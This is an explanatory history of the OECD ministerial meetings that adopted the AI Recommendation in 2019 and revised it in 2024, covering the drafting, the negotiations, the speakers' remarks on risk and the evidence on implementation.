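# The OECD ministerial meetings that adopted (2019) and revised (2024) the AI Principles

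## The OECD, its Recommendations and the AI text drafted for 2019

The OECD AI Principles consist of five values for everyone who builds or uses AI systems and five policies for governments. They form the core of the Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Recommendation), which ministers of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in Paris on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers revised it on 3 May 2024, after systems that generate text and images came into wide use.

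### The OECD and its Council

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income democracies, based in Paris. Twenty countries founded it to promote growth, employment and trade under a treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). It had 36 members in May 2019 and has 38 now. *OECD Membership and the Values of the Organisation* (2018), by the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC), explains that a country that wants to join must show that it is a democracy committed to the rule of law and human rights, with an open market economy. China, one of the two leading AI powers, is not a member and so had no vote on the text.

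All acts of the organisation come from its Council, in which every member has a seat and one vote. The Convention requires "mutual agreement of all the Members", so a single objection can stop a text. A government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text then applies only to the other members.

Members send ambassadors to the Council's ordinary meetings, which the Secretary-General chairs. Once a year they send ministers instead, to the Ministerial Council Meeting, which a country chairs. The Council picks that country and two vice-chairs each year; it picked Slovakia to chair in 2019 and Japan in 2024. The Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years to run the staff, and the Secretary-General may submit proposals at either kind of meeting.

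The Convention gives ministers no powers that ambassadors lack, but a ministerial session adds political weight and publicity. The ambassadors could have adopted the AI Recommendation themselves, and in November 2023 the Council amended one of the Recommendation's definitions without waiting for the next ministerial meeting.

### What a Recommendation is in law

The Convention lets the OECD take decisions, make recommendations and enter into agreements. The notes accompanying the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explain how these differ in legal force. A Decision binds every member that did not abstain, once that member has completed the steps its constitution requires. It creates the same kind of legal obligation as a treaty, though it is not one. An international agreement concluded within the OECD binds its parties, as treaties do.

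A Recommendation is not legally binding. According to the same notes, however, practice gives it "great moral force", and those who join it are expected to do their utmost to carry it out. Members that don't intend to do so usually abstain, though no rule obliges them to. In its current edition, the OECD describes a Recommendation more plainly as a "political commitment" that governments are expected to do their best to fulfil. No court can enforce it, and the AI Recommendation sets no penalty for ignoring it. It relies instead on monitoring and peer pressure.

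A non-binding Recommendation can still influence law and business. The OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines were not binding either, but many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia rest on them, according to the OECD's press release on the AI text (OECD, 2019). Delcker (2019), in *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence*, reports that the London Metal Exchange had announced that by the end of 2022 it would admit only metals that complied with the OECD's guidelines on responsible mineral supply chains. The OECD and its officials chose to cite these precedents, so they show what a Recommendation can do at its best rather than what one usually does.

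Countries outside the OECD can also adhere to the Recommendation. The text invites them to "take due account of, and adhere to" it, and uses the word Adherent for any member or non-member to which it applies. A non-member that adheres takes on the same political commitment as a member but has no vote when the Council revises the text. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania adhered on the day of adoption, bringing the total to 42 countries. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members. By December 2023 there were eight non-member Adherents, according to the OECD's (2024) five-year report to ministers on the Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

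### From a foresight forum to a draft

The OECD began its work on AI in 2016 with a Technology Foresight Forum on the subject. It followed this with a conference called *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies* in October 2017 and with studies of the technology and its economic effects. Only a handful of countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, according to the five-year report. The OECD's staff and delegates concluded that countries needed a stable policy environment across borders for people to trust and adopt AI.

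In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where OECD member governments deal with digital matters, agreed to set up an expert group. (The committee became the Digital Policy Committee in 2024, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024).) The group was to scope principles that would foster trust in AI and its adoption, aiming for a draft Recommendation in 2019. It met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and at the World Government Summit in Dubai that February.

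Wonki Min, a vice-minister at South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, chaired both the group and the committee that was to receive its work. The OECD's list of participants has more than 50 names. Twenty member countries sent delegates, as did the European Commission and three governments outside the OECD: Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. China's government does not appear on the list. Business was also represented, and the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) reports that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft "actively shaped" the text. Two union representatives took part, and so did privacy campaigners, the engineering association IEEE and UNESCO. The invited experts included researchers from MIT and Harvard and staff from two leading AI laboratories, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind.

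These people wanted different things. After the first meeting, the trade unions set out their priorities in TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*: a human in command of AI systems, a right to an explanation, money to help workers keep or change their jobs, and mandatory simulation tests. They complained that many proposals on AI's social impact covered only education and training. In a speech in Paris on 11 March 2019, Marc Rotenberg, who represented civil society in the group, called for a "bold" framework to safeguard fundamental rights, according to his organisation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2019). Business preferred a light touch. On the day of adoption, USCIB (2019) particularly praised the principles because they "are not prescriptive".

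According to the official history, the governments on the committee prepared the draft Recommendation from the expert group's final document and consulted other OECD bodies on it. Press reports at the time credited the experts with drafting the guidelines. Two of the group's subgroups worked on what an AI system is and on the stages of its life cycle, and the OECD's summary of the group's deliberations describes this work as the group's particular contribution. The group's final document also scoped the principles.

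The committee approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019 and agreed to send it to the Council. Dixon (2019), in *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final*, reports that the approval came at about 4 p.m. on Friday 15 March. Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum, had represented civil society in the expert group, and she thought the result strong, particularly on human rights. She also called the text final, with only formal adoption still to come, which would mean that the ministers who met in May had no wording left to settle.

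### What the negotiators disagreed about

Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy policy division and oversaw the drafting, told the National Observer (*Forty-two countries adopt principles for artificial intelligence*, 2019) that the United States had made compromises with other countries and stakeholders throughout the negotiation of the text, but she did not say what it gave up. Neither Dixon nor Fiona Alexander, a US Commerce Department official who also sat in the expert group, identified a disputed clause in the accounts they published that spring.

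The text does not address the largest open question, which is whether AI needs binding rules at all. Carblanc told Delcker that it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate". She argued that AI touches too many sectors for a single set of rules, and that existing national law and human rights law already cover much of it, including liability.

The Trump administration's reasons for wanting this agreement while it was leaving others are better documented. An OECD official told the National Observer that Washington feared Europe was becoming the world's rule-setter after its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology. *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (Alexander, 2019) gave a more diplomatic explanation, saying that OECD members share democratic values and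 that the organisation is a place where the United States can "promote a pro-innovation agenda". The two explanations are broadly compatible, since a non-binding text from like-minded countries suited a government that wanted international principles on AI but did not want the EU to write them.

### The text of 2019

The Recommendation opens with definitions. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" which, given a set of human-defined objectives, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", with "varying levels of autonomy". This wording suited the AI of the time, such as programs that score loan applications or recommend films. It fits chatbots less well, since an essay or a picture is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Under this definition, people also set the objectives. The Council changed both points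 in 2023.

The text also defines AI actors and stakeholders. AI actors are those who take an active part in a system's life cycle, from design and data collection through testing and deployment to daily operation. Stakeholders are everyone involved in or affected by AI, so a job applicant rejected by an AI system is a stakeholder but not an actor. Most of the duties in the first half of the text fall on actors.

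The five values are these:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: stakeholders should steer AI towards good outcomes for people and the planet, such as greater human capabilities and less inequality.
- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as "capacity for human determination".
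- 1.3, transparency and explainability: AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it harms enough plain information to challenge the outcome.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety: AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk at any stage of their life.
- 1.5, accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respect of the other principles.

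The first paragraph of the safety principle states that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable safety risk" in conditions of "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". Under the second paragraph, AI actors should ensure traceability, meaning records of datasets, processes and decisions that allow someone to analyse afterwards why a system produced a given result. Under the third, they should continuously apply "a systematic risk management approach" to each phase of the lifecycle. The risks listed are "privacy, digital security, safety and bias".

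This covers misuse as well as malfunction, and it continues to apply after release. But a company could do very little and still argue that it complied, because the text does not define unreasonable risk or specify who judges it, and the duties vary with circumstances. Traceability need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", and risk management depends on each actor's role and "ability to act".

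The preamble adds wider concerns about economic shifts, competition, changes in the labour market, inequality, democracy and human rights, privacy and data protection, and digital security. It also states that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". The document does not mention disinformation, surveillance, weapons or the possibility of a large-scale catastrophe. It mentions the natural environment as something AI might help to protect, but not the energy that AI consumes. The text touches on human control in the phrase about human determination in 1.2 and in the definition of the lifecycle, which mentions a decision to retire a system, but no clause calls for a means of overriding or shutting down a system that misbehaves.

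The five policies speak to governments:

- 2.1, investing in AI research and development: governments should consider long-term public funding for research and for open, representative datasets, and encourage private money for both.
- 2.2, fostering a digital ecosystem for AI: they should develop the infrastructure that AI needs, and ways to share data safely and legally.
- 2.3, shaping an enabling policy environment for AI: they should consider controlled settings in which developers can test systems, and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition.
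- 2.4, building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation: they should equip people with skills and secure a fair transition for workers, including those who lose their jobs.
- 2.5, international co-operation for trustworthy AI: they should work together, developing countries included, on shared knowledge, technical standards and comparable measurements.

Several of the unions' requests have a counterpart in the OECD text, usually a softer one. The text lists the human in command as one example of a safeguard. Instead of a right to an explanation, it says that AI actors "should" provide information. It promises displaced workers "support" but no fund, and it leaves testing for governments to consider, although the unions wanted it to be obligatory.

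The text ends by instructing the committee to produce practical guidance, with a first progress report to the Council by the end of December 2019, and to give governments a forum for comparing their policies. The committee also had to monitor how Adherents carried out the Recommendation and report to the Council "no later than five years following its adoption", which meant by May 2024.

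## The meeting of 22-23 May 2019 under Slovakia's chairmanship

The AI text was settled in March, so diplomats preparing for the Paris meeting focused on the rest of the agenda, above all on a joint statement that both the United States and the European Union could accept. The fullest inside account is *Digitálna transformácia pre udržateľný rozvoj* (2020), a book in Slovak by Ingrid Brocková, who ran the preparations as Slovakia's ambassador to the OECD. Slovakia's foreign ministry co-published the book, which portrays the Slovak side favourably but also describes openly how close the ministers came to having no joint statement.

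### How Slovakia chose a digital theme

Slovakia joined the OECD in December 2000 and had never chaired a ministerial meeting. Its finance minister, Peter Kažimír, came up with the idea of chairing one at the 2017 meeting, and the Council accepted the candidacy in May 2018. Canada volunteered as a vice-chair over dinner at that year's meeting. Germany's economy minister was also interested, but the German foreign ministry declined. Brocková then approached South Korea, the largest Asian investor in Slovakia and a leader in digital technology.

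The three countries settled on digitalisation in August 2018, and in October the Council approved the title "Harnessing Digital Transition for Sustainable Development: Opportunities and Challenges". People asked why Slovakia had picked this subject, given its standing in digital rankings. Brocková answers that Slovakia chose a field in which it wanted to learn, though a chair can also choose one in which it excels. The OECD had estimated that 40% of jobs in western Slovakia were at risk from automation, the highest figure in any member country.

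The other reason was political. France had focused the 2018 meeting on strengthening multilateralism, which irritated the United States from the start of the preparations. Slovakia wanted a forward-looking and fairly technical subject that would bring members together and keep trade disputes from becoming the focus.

Slovakia's three-point outline of September 2018 covered skills, tax, competition, innovation and measurement, but did not mention AI. Neither did the recorded address in which Prime Minister Peter Pellegrini presented the first draft agenda to the Council that December. The AI Recommendation reached the meeting separately, through the digital committee, and happened to suit the theme. In April 2019, ambassadors from 34 member countries travelled to Bratislava for preparatory consultations with business and the unions, and one round of the discussion dealt with principles for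 governing AI.

Brocková had planned the meeting for 5 and 6 June. Japan, which chaired the G20 group of large economies that year, asked her to move it because the G20's trade and digital ministers were due to meet at the end of the same week. She chose 22 and 23 May, which gave Japan about two weeks to use whatever the OECD adopted before the ministers met.

### The fight over the ministerial statement

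Slovakia wanted a ministerial statement, which needs the consent of every member, because recent meetings had struggled to produce one. The alternative is a chair's statement, which the country in the chair writes on its own authority, often to keep wording that failed to win consensus.

Brocková says in her introduction that ministers had gone two years without full consensus, but in her closing chapter she says three. Her own details support two. In 2017 ministers adopted a joint statement that left out trade and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and Denmark covered both in a chair's statement. In 2018 they agreed on no joint statement, and France issued a chair's statement instead.

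The deputy ambassadors began negotiating the 2019 statement in April. By the end of the month they had a dense draft on the OECD's digital work, with gaps on trade and climate. The US position was the main obstacle on trade, at a time when governments were imposing unilateral measures. The EU, which makes trade policy for all its members, pressed for ambitious wording although trade was not the meeting's main subject. On climate, members disagreed over whether to name the Paris Agreement, from which President Trump had announced the United States would withdraw. Brocková insists that this was not primarily a quarrel between the EU and the United States, though most of the episodes she describes are disagreements between the two.

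The ambassadors took over after 7 May and met every day from 14 to 17 May. On 16 May, when only those two passages seemed unresolved, the US delegation asked for changes to the parts on development aid and social protection, which the others considered settled. France, Germany, Italy and Spain would not accept a text without the Paris Agreement. EU governments were openly frustrated because they had no guarantee that the United States would sign even if they gave way.

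On the morning of Friday 17 May, Brocková proposed a completely new text that emphasised the AI Recommendation. Diplomats drafted a version in the corridor during a break. The chair and vice-chairs were unhappy with it, so they went to the Canadian mission, the nearest to the OECD building, and wrote a statement that did little more than list the legal instruments ministers were about to adopt. Members had until 8 a.m. on Monday to object. At 7.30 a.m. the US representative phoned to ask for more time because Washington had not yet decided. The United States joined the consensus at about 6.30 p.m. on Tuesday, the evening before the meeting opened.

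The OECD's *2019 Ministerial Council Statement* (2019), which ministers adopted on 23 May, is less than a page long. In it, they record adopting the AI Recommendation, revised codes on the free movement of capital and services, anti-corruption guidelines for state-owned companies and a declaration on public-sector innovation. They also ask the OECD to keep analysing the digital transition. The statement does not mention trade or climate, and it mentions AI only in the title of the Recommendation.

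Slovakia used the longer draft in the OECD's *Statement of the MCM 2019 Chair* (2019), which has two parts. The first covers points on which, in the chair's understanding, "All Members" agreed, including those on AI, digital taxation, competition and data protection. The second covers points that only "a prevailing number of Members" accepted, including those on the Paris Agreement and the multilateral trading system. Unlike France the year before, Slovakia did not single out the countries that disagreed. No member responded with a national statement.

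The second part includes some topics related to AI alongside trade and climate. Slovakia placed the future of work there, including help for people in industries that digitalisation harms, although every member had just adopted the AI Recommendation, which promised support for displaced workers. The second part also covers the energy that new technologies use. The fight against disinformation appears in the first part, so members could agree on it in general terms in 2019, but they had not written it into the AI Recommendation.

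### Why AI was easier, and what the United States wanted

The AI Recommendation was easier to agree on partly because specialists had finished the text two months before the political talks became difficult. South Korea's ambassador, Ko Hyoung-kwon, recalls in Brocková's book that the Recommendation was almost complete when the talks on the statement exposed wide differences between members. The subject was also new, and a non-binding text on AI required no government to reverse a policy. On climate, by contrast, each government already had a position on an existing treaty, and on trade many had tariffs of their own to defend or objected to those of others.

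The United States supported the AI Principles, though it was the member most likely to block a text that spring. Delcker wrote that the Trump administration had "finally found an international agreement it can support". Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced US support in Paris. Next TV's *Trump Administration Backs International AI Stewardship Principles* quotes him as saying that "America and likeminded democracies of the world will commit to common AI principles". He wanted "flexible, light touch policy environments" that support basic research and encourage competition. Alexander presented the agreement as matching Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI, which called for working with other countries to keep innovation consistent with American values.

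The US delegation was much less accommodating on other issues. It objected on climate and trade, and it resisted a quick enlargement of the OECD. Six countries had applied to join, but the United States would agree to open talks only with Argentina and Romania. It had also recently declined to back the Christchurch Call, a pledge against online extremism that New Zealand and France launched after the mosque shootings in Christchurch. In Paris, ministers in one of the working groups supported New Zealand's initiative. All members made a softer promise, recorded in Slovakia's chair's statement, to counter terrorist use of the internet "without compromising freedom of expression".

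Fortune (2019) called the AI principles "mostly fluffy stuff" and compared them to motherhood and apple pie, but judged that it was still better for the United States to join than to stay out. The criticism is partly fair. The governments did agree on AI, but the agreement required little of them, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted more demanding rules.

### The adoption and the 42 signatories

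Secretary-General Ángel Gurría introduced the Recommendation on 22 May, after the opening speeches. Pellegrini, who was chairing, congratulated the members and called it an important milestone in international co-operation on AI.

All 36 OECD members and six partner countries adopted the recommendation. The members were 23 of the EU's 28 countries at the time, plus Australia, Canada, Chile, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* noted that China was missing, as were EU countries such as Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus.

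All six partners that signed the AI text were trying to join the OECD, so it is hard to separate their enthusiasm for the principles from their enthusiasm for membership. Colombia had signed its accession agreement and was waiting for ratification, Costa Rica was in accession talks, and Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Romania had applied. Candidates show that they are ready by adhering to OECD instruments. According to Brocková, Brazil had adhered to 74 at the time of the meeting, Argentina to 45, Romania to 42 and Peru to 41. The other two applicants, Croatia with 18 and Bulgaria with 9, did not sign the AI text.

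### What the speakers said about the risks of AI

Pellegrini (2019) gave the most detailed account of what could go wrong with AI. In *MCM 2019 Keynote address by Prime Minister Pellegrini*, he welcomed the AI text, then said it must be clear who is liable when an algorithm causes an accident. He also warned of algorithms that discriminate by origin, gender or race because of biases hidden in historical data.

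He spent longest on work and data. He predicted that AI would replace white-collar jobs as well as manual ones, and named accountants, auditors and clerks. Existing technology could automate almost half the paid tasks in developed economies. He wondered how people would find dignity in a world without work and mentioned a universal basic income, but he put more faith in digital skills and school reform. On data, he argued that the companies that collect the most also end up with the best algorithms, so the winner takes everything. He wanted governments to consider remedies such as "data as labour", under which digital monopolies would pay people for the data that train their systems.

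Pellegrini drew his argument about safety from history. He said that industrialisation had brought accidents, pollution and new weapons, and that nuclear energy had followed a similar course. Engineers had first built computer networks for other purposes, and the networks were still full of vulnerabilities. He concluded that governments should "make security a leading factor in AI design from the very beginning". His next sentence was about cyber-security, so he seems to have meant protection against attackers more than against the system's own errors.

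The text that ministers adopted that day only partly addressed these concerns. It has clauses on fairness, skills and security. On liability, it contains only a general duty of accountability, and it does not provide for paying people for their data.

Gurría was briefer and more general. In the OECD press release, he said that AI was "fuelling anxieties and ethical concerns" and that governments were therefore responsible for making sure AI systems respect a society's values and laws. According to EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019), his speech quoted the computing pioneer Alan Turing's remark that people can see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty that needs doing. He was more specific in a London lecture that September, which he adapted for the OECD's magazine. The adapted version, *Setting course for a human-centred AI* (Gurría, 2019), names automated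 discrimination and growing inequality as dangers. It also cites an OECD estimate that 14% of jobs in member countries were at high risk of automation within 10 to 15 years, with another 32% at risk of disruption.

The other ministers said less about AI itself, at least in Brocková's summaries, which often give a group's conclusions without attributing them to individuals. South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, who had replaced the finance minister at a week's notice, was the calmest, saying in the leaders' panel that governments had faced this kind of challenge before with the internet, personal computers and mobile phones. When Gurría asked the panel which global problems troubled them most, she answered that policymakers were losing sight of facts. Jim Carr, Canada's trade minister, named migration. Sigrid Kaag, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, came closest to the meeting's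 theme, as she worried that digital change was benefiting a chosen few.

Carr also chaired the working group on competition, which did discuss AI. Its members noted that firms owning both the technology and the data-gathering platforms could make it harder for newcomers to enter a market. Kratsios spoke in a group on data governance with Japan's economy minister, Hiroshige Seko. Participants mainly discussed data as a resource for growth. In his published remarks on the principles, Kratsios emphasized innovation and shared values and named no particular danger. Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, spoke in the group on digital security and privacy. Ministers in that group compared data to oil and supported letting it flow freely across borders as long as people could trust how others handled it, a priority of Japan's G20 presidency.

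None of these speeches and summaries mentions the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. Pellegrini came closest, saying that technology could be "a conqueror as easily as it can be our liberator". He also imagined AI replacing politicians one day, but he treated that idea lightly and moved on to automated tax returns and building permits. He had been blunter in private, though about what people might do with AI. In a meeting with Gurría on 11 March, according to Brocková, he called AI and high-precision missiles the greatest threats of the age because nobody knew all the ways in which they could be misused. The official video invitation to the ministerial meeting showed Pellegrini and Gurría re-enacting a scene from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity.

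### The G20 principles and the AI Policy Observatory

Japan used the two weeks it had gained. The G20 adopted its own AI Principles on 9 June 2019, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. The G20's leaders endorsed them at their Osaka summit later that month, where Gurría welcomed the decision, as the OECD Observer (2019) reported. Gurría described the G20 principles as "largely drawn from" the OECD text. Pellegrini may have helped a little, since in March he had told Gurría that the Recommendation would be a good subject for his coming talks with Japan's prime minister.

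The G20's endorsement of principles modelled on the Recommendation was the most important consequence of the Paris meeting in its first year. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa belong to the G20 but not the OECD, so they endorsed these principles without having had a vote on the Recommendation. Their commitment was weaker, however, because endorsing the G20 principles did not make a country an Adherent or bring it under the OECD's monitoring. None of the six had adhered to the Recommendation by December 2023.

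In the OECD chair's statement, all members also welcomed plans for an AI Policy Observatory, which the OECD launched in February 2020. In a 2019 foreword to an OECD report, Gurría described it as "an inclusive hub for public policy on AI" that would help countries encourage and monitor the development of trustworthy systems. It was meant to gather evidence on what governments were doing and turn the principles into practical guidance, work the Recommendation had assigned to the digital committee.

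## The meeting of 2-3 May 2024 under Japan's chairmanship

The Recommendation required the digital committee to report within five years on how governments were carrying it out, and AI changed a great deal in that time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and generative AI, which produces text, images or video on request, soon came into wide public use. The OECD (2024) reported that venture capital investment in generative AI start-ups had grown ninefold since 2019 and that demand for AI skills had risen by 130%.

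### Hiroshima, the UK summit and the first AI laws

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI. By December they had endorsed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

Japan also regarded the OECD text as partly its own work. In *Results of the Meeting of the OECD Council at Ministerial Level* (2024), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications traces the Principles to a 2016 G7 meeting in Takamatsu, where Japan argued for international guidelines on AI research and development. Chairing the 2024 OECD meeting let Japan bring its G7 work on AI together with the OECD Principles.

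The United Kingdom had hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its participants discussed the risk that humans might lose control of AI systems, which the ministers had hardly addressed in 2019. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute to do research, and the summit commissioned a report on the state of the science. South Korea and France were to host further summits.

Binding rules on AI were also close to adoption. By April 2024 the EU was in the last stages of passing its AI Act, and negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had finished the text of a treaty on AI. In 2019 Carblanc had thought it too early to know what to regulate, but five years later several Adherents had decided what they would regulate.

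### The evidence put before ministers

The OECD's five-year report is dated 24 April 2024, eight days before the ministers met. The Digital Policy Committee prepared it through a working party on AI governance. The body responsible for the Principles therefore assessed them itself, largely with information from the governments that had signed up to them.

Most of that information comes from a survey in which the OECD twice a year invites officials in each country to describe new AI policies, including their budgets and target groups. The OECD has kept a database of national AI policies since 2020. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which the 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one.

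About 400 initiatives concerned the digital ecosystem, which includes computing capacity and data sharing. More than 300 concerned inclusive growth and sustainable development, about 290 research, and over 200 skills. These figures add up to more than the database's total, which means that many initiatives must count under several principles. The initiatives also differ greatly in weight. The Netherlands requires public authorities to assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights, while Denmark's Gigaword project promotes language models in Danish.

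The OECD concluded that the evidence "indicates progress" on each of the ten principles. It expressed a clear reservation about only one, on jobs and skills, where it found few efforts to monitor AI's effects on the labour market.

The survey could not show what governments thought of the Principles, so in December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its working party. The questions covered difficulties, the Principles' continued relevance, and the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Respondents chose their top five risks from a ready-made list. Cybersecurity threats and disinformation came first, followed by bias and discrimination and by safety risks.

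The OECD attributes this ranking to "most Adherents", but only seven respondents answered the question, so the majority may have been as small as four. Seventeen answered the matching question on opportunities, and they put productivity first, ahead of healthcare and innovation. A top-five list also counts how many respondents worry about a risk without measuring how serious they think it is. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what 46 governments feared, though the G7 had separately made disinformation a priority.

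Respondents widely saw governing advanced AI as the most important and most urgent policy task. They also gave weight to people's safety and to aligning AI systems' objectives with human values.

### Whether voluntary principles change anything

Critics of texts like this one argue that governments can endorse broad, voluntary principles and then carry on as before. Some Adherents expressed similar doubts. Most told the OECD that adhering had helped them, for instance by giving them a starting point for a national strategy. But some found it hard to turn general values into practical measures, and others lacked technical knowledge or money. Several thought the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation. One wanted more work on whether the Principles were effective, particularly against the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Some asked the OECD to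 set up benchmarks for implementation.

The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a blog post about the revision, argues that a non-binding text suits countries with different cultures and economies because each can adapt it to local conditions at a manageable pace, and that adopting it is still a strong commitment. It also concedes that the Principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI" and that much depends on how countries write them into their own strategies and laws. This argument explains well why so many governments have joined, but it doesn't show that joining changed what they did, since a government can also adapt the text to fit its existing plans.

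The number of initiatives also does not show whether the Principles led to them. Some of the OECD's examples are older than the Principles, including a 2016 French law on the transparency of government algorithms and an Estonian language technology programme that began in 2018. The count for the digital ecosystem includes AI measures taken in response to COVID-19.

Comparing Adherents with other countries would be more informative, though the database allows this only crudely. The Adherents and the EU had reported about 18 initiatives each, and the other 23 jurisdictions about 7 each. But most Adherents are rich countries with large administrations and long experience of reporting to the OECD, so they would probably have reported more in any case.

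Direct borrowing is better evidence of influence. The drafters of the EU's AI Act and of the Council of Europe's treaty both used the OECD's definition of an AI system, as updated in 2023. Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Turkey reported that their national strategies draw on the Principles, and the British government based its guidance for regulators on them. The influence on the two binding texts is the easiest to verify, but it is narrow, because a definition determines which systems a law covers and legislators still had to decide what developers must do.

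The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit group outside the OECD, reviews AI policy country by country in *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*. The Center lists the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, which it calls the first legally binding treaty on AI, among the key developments of 2024. In its entry on the OECD, it notes broader "efforts to implement" the Principles but not the results of those efforts.

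The OECD (2026) has since published an index that combines many indicators to track how far governments have carried out the Recommendation. This should work better than counting initiatives. But the OECD built the index around the five policies for governments, so it is not designed to test whether AI developers respect the five values, including safety. A country's score could also rise for reasons unrelated to the Recommendation.

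### The AI event of 2 May

Japan chaired the ministerial meeting for the first time in ten years, on the 60th anniversary of its OECD membership. Mexico and the Netherlands were vice-chairs. According to the OECD (2024), four people opened the meeting: Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida; Mathias Cormann, who had succeeded Gurría as Secretary-General; the Dutch deputy prime minister, Karien van Gennip; and Mexico's finance minister, Rogelio Ramírez de la O.

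Kishida's delegation included Takeaki Matsumoto, the minister for internal affairs and communications, and the ministers for foreign affairs, trade and economic policy. Taro Kono, who had attended in 2019 as foreign minister, returned as minister for digital transformation.

The main announcement on AI came at a side event. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), it began at 10.55 a.m. on 2 May, and Kishida attended for about 20 minutes. He launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, made up of 49 countries and regions that support the G7's work. All the OECD members joined except Israel and Switzerland. Eight countries that had not adhered to the OECD's Recommendation also joined, including India, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, but China did not.

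Some press reports made the group sound stronger than it was. Newsday (2024), in an Associated Press report, called it a framework for the "regulation and use" of generative AI, and Nordot (2024) reported that Kishida had pledged to take the lead in formulating global regulations. Kishida called the group "a voluntary framework". Its members promised to work on carrying out the G7's principles and code, which are not binding.

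### What the speakers said about risk

Kishida (2024), in *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, said that generative AI could help with healthcare and climate change, but that governments must also "confront the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation". Disinformation was the only specific danger he named, and he returned to it later in the speech. He proposed international governance and better technology as remedies. He said Japan would support tools that verify who created a piece of content and set up a centre in Tokyo for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group that Canada and France had founded to run research and pilot projects.

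Cormann praised Japan's efforts and stressed that governments now had to implement both the Hiroshima texts and the revised Principles. In the OECD's press release he said the revision would help policymakers "keep pace with technology", again without naming a danger. The rest of the release named risks to privacy, security, fairness and well-being, which it described as "developing at an unprecedented speed and scale" and already causing harm through discrimination, false information and distorted markets.

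Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online. He stressed the importance of the guiding principles and the code of conduct, thanked Kishida, and said he hoped countries of the Global South would take part. Mexico's under-secretary for foreign trade, Alejandro Encinas Nájera, and Singapore's minister in charge of trade relations, Grace Fu, promised to be active in the group. The official summaries record no warning about AI from any of the three. It was easy for Altman to give his support, because the code is voluntary and addressed to companies like his.

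Ministers discussed the revised Principles in the formal meeting, during the first half of a session on emerging challenges. Matsumoto chaired that half. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports that he pointed to the rapid development of generative AI since 2019 and called the interoperability of AI governance crucial, meaning that different countries' rules should work together. The ministry mentions no particular risk in its account.

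None of the speakers in these published accounts listed the dangers in as much detail as Pellegrini had in 2019. Kishida did not mention loss of control in his speech, and it does not appear in the summaries of the other speakers' remarks, although governments had debated it in Britain only six months earlier. The OECD explains in its blog post that the Principles deal with "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which it studies in other ways. That distinction is hard to reconcile with the five-year report, in which the OECD cited the debate on loss of control as a reason for adding a safety clause.

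### The ministerial statement

The ministers adopted the revised Recommendation and a joint statement at the closing ceremony. The OECD's *2024 Ministerial Council Statement* (2024) has 18 numbered paragraphs, while the 2019 statement filled less than a page. The 2024 statement covers the Paris Agreement and the multilateral trading system, the two subjects that had nearly prevented a joint text in 2019. All 38 members issued it, together with the EU and four countries then negotiating to join: Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania.

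One long paragraph deals with digital matters, mostly AI. The ministers welcomed the revision and asked the OECD to support its implementation worldwide. They said that the G7's Hiroshima principles and code "complement the implementation of the Recommendation".

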